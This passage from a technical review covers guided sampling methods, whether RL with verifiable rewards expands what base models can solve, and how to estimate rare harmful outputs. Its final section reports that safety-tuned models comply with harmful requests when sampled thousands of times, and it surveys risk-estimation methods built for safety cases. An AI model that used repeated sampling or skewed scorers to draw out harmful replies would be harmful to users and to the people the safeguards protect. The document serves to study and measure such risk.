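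The sum is hard to compute because it runs over exponentially many endings. The correction factor in power sampling is an ideal guide of this kind, so nobody can compute it exactly. Partial outputs may be hard to check even when finished ones are easy. Botta and colleagues use the example of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice takes only addition, but a program that could always tell whether a partial choice can still succeed would solve an NP-hard problem.

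Developers can instead train a model, often called a process verifier or process reward model, to approximate ψ*. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the popular method. Developers have the base model finish many partial outputs, score the results, and train the verifier to predict the final score from the partial text.

Training the guide this way requires examples of success, which are the rare outputs the guide was supposed to help find. If the behaviour has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 complete outputs have a 99% chance of containing no success. Every training label is then zero, and the best-fitting guide gives every partial output the same score, so it can't help choose between them. Starting halfway does not help. In the 20-step task, one text in 1,024 is still on track after ten steps, and that text needs about 1,024 completions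 to produce one success. Since we don't know which text is on track, we have to complete all of them that many times, which again takes about a million completions.

Zhao and colleagues train their guide by contrasting partial texts from the target distribution with partial texts from the base model. Without examples from the target, they have to estimate the target side of the contrast by sampling with the help of the guide they are still training.

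Information from another source can help here. A developer can train the guide on easier prompts where successes are common, or on individual steps that people have marked as right or wrong. A developer can also write the guide by hand. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which describes a way to generate sentences with a chosen grammatical construction, suggests scoring partial sentences by whether they contain words typical of that construction.

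### Checking text while the model writes it

Step-by-step sampling suits code because software can often find a mistake before the code is complete. Loula and colleagues tested SMC, with ten partial outputs at a time, on four tasks: writing formal descriptions of planning goals, strings representing drug-like molecules, Python programs for data science, and SQL database queries. The base model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, except for data science, which used Llama 3 70B.

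A mask enforced the grammar of each formal language except Python, which the 70B model already wrote reliably. Slower checks tested for other mistakes, for example by running an unfinished program on a test case or verifying that a query's columns belonged to its tables. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on drug-likeness.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
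|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask only | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| All checks, weights applied at the end | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All checks, SMC | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The last two rows use the same checks, so the difference between them comes from resampling along the way. The difference is large for planning goals and molecules, modest for data science and zero for SQL. SMC did at least as well as end weighting with a tenth as many partial outputs on every task except planning goals, where it did better with a fifth as many.

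Some of the improvement over the base model comes from information that an ordinary user might not have. The planning check simulates a plan already known to be correct, and the data science check uses the task's own test case. Also, none of these behaviours is very rare. Even on planning goals, the base model succeeds about once in 16 attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about one-in-a-million behaviour.

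### The cost of each token

Masking is slow when a constraint has no special structure, because the program may have to check more than 100,000 tokens at every step. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes drawing a token from the base model, checking it, and drawing again if the constraint forbids it. If the allowed tokens have total probability Z, this takes 1/Z draws on average, which is exp(KL) for that step.

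Their improved version never draws the same forbidden token twice. The expected number of rejections is then

sum over forbidden tokens x of p(x) / (p(x) + Z)

Suppose the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.001, and two forbidden tokens have probabilities 0.99 and 0.009. Simple rejection takes 1,000 draws on average. The improved version takes about three, because it removes each forbidden token after drawing it once. A second round of draws estimates Z, which SMC needs for its weights.

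Lipkin and colleagues found that the number of checks rises with the KL divergence between the constrained and unconstrained next-token distributions. Most steps needed only two or three checks, because the model was already likely to write something allowed. On a pattern-matching task, the method was as accurate as full masking but took 0.16 seconds per example instead of 6.91. Enforcing constraints also takes less computation as base models improve, because a better model needs less correction.

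The estimate of Z also helps detect when a partial output is unlikely to have a valid continuation. If no word may have more than five letters, a masked model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. The model then gives hardly any probability to allowed continuations, so the weight falls sharply and SMC drops the sentence. On planning goals, the full method with five partial outputs scored 0.528, compared with 0.205 for drawing ten complete outputs and discarding the invalid ones. On SQL, the full method was again no better.

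### How errors in a guide accumulate

A learned guide is never exact, and small errors can add up over a long output. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the task is to avoid *c*. Suppose the guide overrates any text ending in *a* by 10%. A sampler that follows the guide one letter at a time then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,238 *a*'s, whereas a correct sampler would almost never write more than 5,200. Every string still avoids *c*, so this error matters only to someone who needs the right distribution. If any correct answer will do, a worse error is giving a low score to the only promising start.

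Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, work out how accurate a guide has to be. An ideal guide's score for a text equals its average score one step later. If these two numbers can differ by a factor of up to 1 + ε, then in the worst case any sampler needs time proportional to at least

(1 + ε)^(2T/3)

for an output of T steps. With 100 steps, this factor is about 10²⁰ for ε = 1, about 575 for ε = 0.1, and about 2 for ε = 0.01. Zhu and Lu also prove that SMC's cost grows only polynomially with T if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Their guarantee for SMC has a larger exponent, about 6T, so an error of 10% per step could still be disastrous over 100 steps.

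These per-step errors cause harm when they build up in one direction. If the guide stays within a fixed factor of ψ* however long the output is, a sampler that can backtrack avoids needing exponential compute. Rohatgi and colleagues propose one called VGB, which either adds a token or deletes the last one at each move. The chance of adding a given token is proportional to its base probability times the guide's score for the longer text, and the chance of deleting is proportional to the guide's score for the current text.

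Deleting tokens helps when a guide's scores reveal mistakes late. If the scores reflect only the previous choice and not the current one, a sampler that never goes back gains nothing from them. VGB can delete the previous token and choose again. As long as the final scores are exact, the distribution of its finished outputs approaches the target distribution even if the guide's errors never shrink.

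VGB's running time grows roughly with the cube of the output's length, which a modified version would reduce to the square. Quadratic growth is far slower than exponential growth, but the square of 1,000 is still a million. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB by asking a small model for 32-token sentences without the letter e. Its sentences were more coherent than those produced with a mask, but VGB generally took more computation.

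In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar guarantee for SMC, which has the advantage of running its partial outputs in parallel. The guarantee holds if the target never makes a next step much more probable than the base model does, and if the guide is reasonably accurate on average. The number of partial outputs then needs to grow at most with the square of the length. The bound is cautious. For the 20-step task, it requires 80,000 partial outputs to come within 10% of the target distribution, although ten are usually enough to find a success.

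They also showed that, with an imperfect guide, any method that decides which partial outputs to keep without looking ahead needs more of them as the output length grows, although the proven minimum rises extremely slowly.

### Learned guides on mathematics and agents

Golowich and colleagues then tried SMC on MATH500, using a small Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter model that Qwen's developers had trained to judge mathematical steps. With 32 partial outputs, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. This is stronger evidence than a higher average accuracy, which SMC could achieve while doing worse on many problems.

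But the theory did not predict which guides would work best. Guides further from the ideal often gave higher accuracy, probably because they penalized wrong partial solutions more heavily. Such a guide may also remove some correct solutions, which ruins the match to the target distribution but does not lower accuracy if another correct solution remains.

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply SMC to agents available only through a company's API, with no access to weights or token probabilities. Each step is an action in an environment, such as a search in an online shop. They run the agent on training tasks, train a small open model to predict future reward from what has happened so far, and use its predictions to decide which attempts to copy or drop.

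The table compares 15 attempts under this method with best-of-15 for two older OpenAI models. Both methods return the attempt with the highest reward. WebShop is a shopping task, SciWorld is a set of simulated science experiments, and TextCraft is a crafting game.

| Agent | Task | One attempt | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | WebShop | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
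| GPT-4.1-mini | SciWorld | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | TextCraft | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.1 | WebShop | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| GPT-5.1 | SciWorld | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.1 | TextCraft | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

The method performs best in five of the six cases, but most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from making 15 attempts. Hwang and colleagues estimate that 15 guided attempts generally do as well as 20 unguided ones, a reduction of about 25%. This is useful, but much smaller than the reduction in the 20-step example.

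A bad guide can make results worse, as the loss on TextCraft shows. GPT-5.1 usually succeeded there with short, similar attempts, so the guide had few failures to learn from and probably dropped some good attempts. In general, though, training the guide mattered. When Hwang and colleagues only prompted a model to estimate each attempt's chance of success, the results were not consistently better than best-of-15.

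They also compared the method with GRPO on SciWorld, using the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for both. With 25 attempts per task, the guided but unchanged model scored higher than the one trained with GRPO. The trained model doesn't need 25 attempts, however, so sampling is the better choice only when training is impossible or there are few tasks.

### Why the support stays the same

None of these methods can produce an output that the base model gives zero probability. VGB can backtrack, but it never adds a token whose base probability is zero. Zhao and colleagues' formula for the ideal guide applies only to partial texts with positive base probability.

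Step-by-step sampling can increase how much of the base model's support is reachable with a given number of generation steps. With 2,000 steps, someone can draw 100 complete 20-step attempts, enough for a fair chance of finding a behaviour with a probability of one in 100. With a reliable check after every step, the same number of steps can reach a behaviour 10,000 times rarer. But if a proof's opening lines look no better than a thousand wrong starts, sampling step by step doesn't help without a guide that can distinguish the right opening from the wrong ones.

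## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the base model cannot

Sampling from a fixed model repeats the search for every prompt, whereas RLVR searches during training and stores the results in the weights. If RLVR only makes existing answers more likely, the trained model is a stored reweighting of its base model. It gives in one attempt an answer that the base model would give once in a hundred attempts, but it still fails on questions that the base model practically never solves. The ceiling would then limit training as well as sampling. But if trained models solve questions that their base models can't solve in any feasible number of attempts, the ceiling limits only methods that leave the weights unchanged.

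Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@k for the base and RL-trained models as k grows. At k = 1 the comparison shows which model is more reliable, while at large k it shows roughly which questions each model can solve at all.

### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on many pairs of models. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 models at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR, mostly with GRPO on school and competition problems. They used six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images, where the starting models already had some post-training. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts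 per question.

The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, even trained models that led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 scored below their base models at large k.

A model can improve on average while losing the ability to solve some questions. Suppose a base model answers each of 100 questions correctly 5% of the time. After training, it answers 70 of them correctly 90% of the time and never solves the other 30. Training raises pass@1 from 5% to 63%, but the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 70%. The base model's pass@k exceeds 70% at k = 24 and reaches 99.9% at k = 128.

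Real gaps are often much smaller and depend on how long training lasts. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 new ones and on MATH500.

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
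| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the trained model solves almost as many of the new problems as the base model within 256 attempts, and slightly more of MATH500. It falls clearly behind only with more training. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models slightly outperformed the base model on MATH500 with 256 attempts. The paper's own data therefore don't support the claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark, though long training does seem to make models fail questions the base model could solve. Wu and colleagues saw the same trend in a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on a set of olympiad problems. After 30 steps, it solved 13 questions that the base model had not and failed 22 that the base model had solved. After 300 steps, those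 counts were 5 and 61.

Exact reweighting towards correct answers can't explain these losses. One possible cause is the small number of attempts per prompt. A rarely solved question often gets no correct attempt to reinforce, while updates for other questions keep changing the model's weights. Yue and colleagues found a higher pass@128 with 32 attempts per prompt than with eight, but they also stopped the 32-attempt run early, which might explain the difference. In their test, a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Nobody has explained this result, and in theory the penalty should help. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to match the variety of the base model's output recovered only a little of the gap.

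### Whether the reasoning was already there

A base model might reach some of its large-k successes by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, the base model had correct reasoning for five of six questions (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for four of six.

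The samples are small, and the readers may have been generous. The paper prints two base-model solutions as correct. One of them, to a problem about the belongings of 900 residents of a town, reaches the right answer, 73, because two arithmetic mistakes cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, so the answer isn't a pure guess, but a careful marker wouldn't call the solution correct.

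The two models also solved largely the same questions. Of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those 20.

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that all the trained model's lines of reasoning already existed in the base model. Their evidence is a perplexity test. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that a model assigns high probability to the text's tokens on average. They sampled 16 answers from each model for each of two AIME problems and measured the perplexity of the answers under the base model. The trained model's answers had perplexities similar to the lowest ones among the base model's own answers.

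Two problems are a small sample, and averaging over tokens can hide a single very unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token answer is ordinary except for one step, to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That step adds 13.8 nats in total, or 0.0138 per token, and raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. The answer would look typical on this test, even though the base model would need about a million attempts to take that step. The overlap in solved questions is better evidence than perplexity.

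### What longer training gains and loses

Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had fairly short training runs. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, using a KL penalty and periodically replacing the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL reported solutions that sampling from the starting model could not reach, with the largest gains where that model had struggled.

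Four of those developers later co-wrote a less favourable assessment with Wu and colleagues. The revised version (2026) classifies each question by whether either model solves it at least once in up to 8,192 attempts for mathematics and usually 1,024 or 2,048 for other subjects.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
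| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more solvable questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost about 7% of the questions its starting model could solve, and only 9 of the 48 it gained were in mathematics.

None of the "base" models in this table came straight from pretraining. The first four started from models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Phi-4-reasoning had also learned from reasoning traces, and the OLMo model had already had supervised and preference tuning. These comparisons therefore measure how much RLVR adds to a model that already imitates a good reasoner, and they provide little evidence about how much it could improve a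 model straight from pretraining.

On some individual tasks, ProRL's advantage over its starting model disappeared or reversed when both had many attempts. In hard graph colouring, a model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. ProRL solved 96% of these puzzles in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. A stored reweighting should produce this pattern, and the gain in single-attempt accuracy is still a large practical improvement. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

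On three tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest budget tested.

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming rows of digits | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Planning how to move boxes | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |

The box-planning gap is the most convincing evidence that training created a new ability, because it barely changes between 2,048 and 16,384 attempts. The colouring gap looks like it would close with enough attempts. At 256 attempts, the starting model solved 29% of the colouring puzzles and ProRL solved all of them, but most of the difference had gone by 4,096. A comparison that stopped at 256 attempts would have suggested that training had created a new ability for colouring as well.

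Some of the original advantage also came from formatting. ProRL had trained on this family of puzzles and had learned the answer format the checker required. The starting model got no credit when it put spaces between the letters of a correct palindrome or wrote repeated prime factors as a power. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker less strict before counting gains. They suspect that the remaining gains come from combining operations that the starting model could already perform, though unreliably. If so, RLVR trained the model to combine existing abilities that the starting model almost never combined.

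### A trillion parameters and agents with tools

The models discussed so far have at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger model might have more for training to bring out. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, without any human-written reasoning. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening.

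This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a pretrained model solves at a large sampling budget, and it contradicts the claim that base models always do better at large k. But it comes from a single run, and part of the early rise might come from learning the answer format. The reward required the model to put its reasoning and answer inside particular tags and then stop, which pretrained models often fail to do. Tang and colleagues describe the new reasoning patterns as dormant before training, and call the model's pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound". On their account, training reached parts of the base model's support that 1,024 samples had missed.

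Tools could also make a difference, because an agent can use what it finds in one step to decide on the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a search tool it could use for up to five rounds, and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use the tool up to T times. The critical test used 100 "bridge" questions, such as "What nationality is this film's director?", where the agent must find the director's name before looking up the nationality.

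With 64 attempts, the trained agent solved 81 bridge questions and the original agent solved 77. The trained agent solved five that the original did not, and failed on one that the original solved. It was slightly worse than the original with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and better with many, the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what tool-using agents can do.

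The numbers are too small to support that. If each of the six changed questions was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen 22% of the time. On 100 maths problems unrelated to the training, the trained agent gained three and lost three, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The trained agent also tried more varied searches, averaging 45.5 different sequences per question instead of 40.1. Slightly more random behaviour could by itself lower the score with one attempt and raise it with 64.

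Zhai and colleagues say that training reweights strategies the original agent already had, and that this can expand the set of solved questions only if the original agent occasionally uses the right strategy. This is the stored-reweighting view, applied to an agent whose 64 attempts were too few to show everything it could do.

### What the training changes

Three papers from October 2026 examine where the gains come from. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, using eight attempts per problem in physics and mathematics. It divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the corresponding figure for problems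 that only the starting model solved.

For example, suppose a model finishes half its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. After training, it finishes 80% of its answers and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 68%. By Yang's formulas, leaving reach aside, finishing accounts for 25.5 points of the 28-point gain, or (0.80 − 0.50) × 0.85, and reliability accounts for 2.5 points, or 0.50 × (0.85 − 0.80).

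In the real models, finishing within the token limit accounted for 82% of the change at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Raising the limit can produce much of this gain without training. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when they could use 64,000 tokens. When the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain from training was in reliability.

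Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets and averaged 0.3 points on physics. This is evidence against the view that RLVR creates new abilities, especially because the test tends to overcount them. A problem that the starting model solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of eight straight failures, so it can look like a new ability when the trained model solves it. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about five (3.5%) held up on resampling or reading. However, all 20 models started from reasoning models, so the result has the same limitation as Wu and colleagues' table.

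In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then used the base and trained models together to generate text. When both models had the same most likely next token, the base model generated the token as usual. When the most likely tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of tokens, they used the trained model's.

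| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Using the trained model's choices for those few tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model open with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% on its own. That part of the gain amounts to a better prompt, which a user could type. The later choices mattered more. When the mixture used the base model's own most likely token at the same points, it scored only 14.7%, so choosing more decisively there doesn't alone explain the improvement.

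The paper's subtitle refers to decisions that the base model would not make. This slightly overstates the result, since the test shows only that they weren't the base model's most likely choices. Many may have been its second most likely. A reasonably likely second option is easy to sample once but hard to sample at every important point, which fits the earlier calculation that a modest gain in reliability per step can replace an enormous number of complete attempts.

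Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling, which had come close to GRPO on MATH500 in Karan and Du's experiments. On AIME 2024 it scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model, and it left more answers unfinished. So if RLVR stores a reweighting, that reweighting isn't based only on the base model's own confidence. The answer checker supplies information about which of the model's less favoured choices lead to correct answers.

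Reasoning models write "wait" before reconsidering a step, a habit people often credit to reinforcement learning. The word became more common during DeepSeek's early training runs, which led to talk of an "aha moment". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word in 120 models and checkpoints. In 18 cases, developers had applied RLVR to a pretrained model that hardly used it. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points in these cases, but in 17 of them "wait" still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens, including one in which the trained model wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens.

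In the OLMo-3 model, "wait" was almost absent after the main stage of pretraining. It appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after the next stage, whose data included reasoning traces, and 4.9 times by the end of pretraining. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 12.4. This is consistent with reweighting that amplifies what the base model already does. However, a model could check its work without using the word. Most of these models also improved without it, which is evidence against treating "wait" as the source of RLVR's gains.

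### Learning from a teacher

Distillation trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and a version trained by RLVR. The distilled model was clearly ahead of the base model at every k. They conclude that distillation adds reasoning patterns the base model lacked. The comparison is unequal because the distilled model received far more information than right-or-wrong grades provide.

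In a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same 103,000 maths problems in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.1%. Across six benchmarks, DAPO produced a net loss of solvable questions on four, and fine-tuning on none.

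Imitation doesn't always widen what a model can do. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned their search agent on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions they had used for GRPO. Afterward, the agent could no longer solve seven bridge questions and could solve three new ones, and the number of different search sequences it produced per question fell from 40.1 to 14.7. Nine bridge questions were solvable only by the GRPO agent and one only by the fine-tuned agent, a split that chance would rarely produce. The demonstrations followed a standard pattern built from the dataset's annotations, so the agent probably learned one way of searching and lost others. Imitating varied reasoning from a strong model seems to work much better.

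Kou and colleagues found that student models easily learn new behaviors from teacher models. Of 14 models that did not use the word "wait" before training on reasoning traces, 13 used it afterward.

Distillation also requires a good teacher. In the Ring-Zero project, a 104-billion-parameter model scored 71.2% on AIME 2024 after its own reinforcement learning and 86.2% after distillation, but its teacher was the trillion-parameter model, which had gained its skill through reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues point out that distillation can only pass on what some model already knows. Imitation can therefore raise a student's ceiling, but the most capable model has to improve in some other way.

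### Lucky guesses, faulty checkers and the choice of k

Pass@k gives full credit for one success no matter how many attempts fail, so a small chance of wrongly earning credit on each attempt, such as by guessing, becomes large at high k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right within 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192.

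Models don't guess uniformly, but base models give more varied answers than their RL-trained versions. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues measured an answer entropy of 2.15 nats for ProRL's starting model and 1.24 for ProRL, equivalent to about 8.6 and 3.5 equally common answers. More varied answers give the starting model more chances to hit the right one by accident, so some of its lead at high k may be luck. Luck can't explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also found that the curves cross in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests and a guess is very unlikely to succeed.

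Faulty checkers have the same effect. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, a model that never answers correctly would appear to solve 56% of questions within 8,192 attempts at each. The risk is greatest when another language model grades the answers, as with the factual questions in Wu and colleagues' study.

A measure called CoT-pass@k counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are valid. Tu and colleagues report that RLVR's gains often look larger on this measure, which suggests that ordinary pass@k overstates what base models can do. They caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They also list errors that exaggerate RLVR's gains, such as comparing a trained model's best of many samples with a base model's single attempt. If a benchmark's problems were in the pretraining data, some of a base model's rare successes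 may come from memorized answers.

A failure to solve a question is also hard to interpret. For each number of attempts, the table gives the highest success probability consistent, at 95% confidence, with all of them failing.

| Attempts without success | Success probability could be as high as | Study that used about this many |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | Yang |
| 64 | 4.6% | Zhai and colleagues |
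| 1,024 | 0.29% | Yue and colleagues, on AIME |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | Wu and colleagues, on mathematics |

Even in the last row, the base model might solve the question once in 2,700 attempts. Chance also affects which questions each model solves. If two models each have a success probability of one in 8,192, there is a 23% chance that only the first solves the question in 8,192 attempts and the same chance that only the second does. Some of ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses are surely due to chance, though chance alone wouldn't make losses more than three times as common as gains.

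Whether RLVR solves new problems therefore depends on the sampling budget. With 64 attempts at each 20-point colouring puzzle, it clearly does, since ProRL solves all of them and its starting model solves 19%. With 4,096 attempts, the starting model solves 90%. Its answers to maths problems average about 10,000 tokens. If its attempts at these puzzles are as long, 4,096 attempts use about 40 million tokens per puzzle, nearly three times what Claude used to find the core of its 3-SAT algorithm.

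## Whether low probability keeps harmful behaviour out

The safety case for the ceiling holds only if harmful behaviour is absent from the base model or rare enough to stay rare. How rare it must be depends on how much people use the model. A behaviour with a probability of one in ten million would almost certainly not appear in a test of 10,000 responses, but it would appear about 100 times in a billion responses. Best-of-100 with a scorer that wrongly favours the behaviour could raise that to 10,000 times, the most the ratio cap allows.

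A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone keeps asking. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-tuned models. They first generated one reply to each request by always choosing the most probable next token, then drew 10,000 replies at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 |
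|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge classified replies as harmful or not. Even rare errors would add up over 10,000 replies, but Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge makes very few, at least on Olmo's replies. Most of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models is therefore probably real.

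### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

A developer who relies on harmful replies being rare has to measure how rare they are, and ordinary sampling does this poorly. If the model gives a harmful reply one time in 10,000, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of including one. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which draws replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights them. If that version gives harmful replies half the time, 500 samples contain about 250 of them. Each is 5,000 times less probable under the real model, so it counts as 1/5,000 of a reply, and the estimated rate is (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

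This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Ordinary rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful reply by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each is the probability that a random input makes a model produce a particular token. The models had at most four layers and always produced their most probable next token, so only the input was random. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

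One group of methods used importance sampling, this time to search for inputs that produce the token. The other group extrapolated from the model's internal activations. Its main method splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find at least one input that triggers the behaviour. Extrapolation can give an estimate without such an input, which makes it attractive for a safety case, where nobody may have found the worrying inputs.

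Both approaches do poorly on the rarest events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate because its two parts aren't independent. The paper's alternative, which resembles SMC, moves a population of activations through a series of thresholds and multiplies the chances of passing each one, so six thresholds that each let through a tenth give an estimate of one in a million. This was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method's upward bias could make it the better choice. A developer arguing that a model is safe should probably prefer overestimates.

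### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models and a different kind of extrapolation. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's reply shows the behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the largest ones. They therefore ask how the largest probability p grows with the number of queries n, and they assume that for large n

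−log(−log p) = A + B × log n

where A and B are constants. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, and the forecast multiplies it by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in n.

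| Queries | Highest probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
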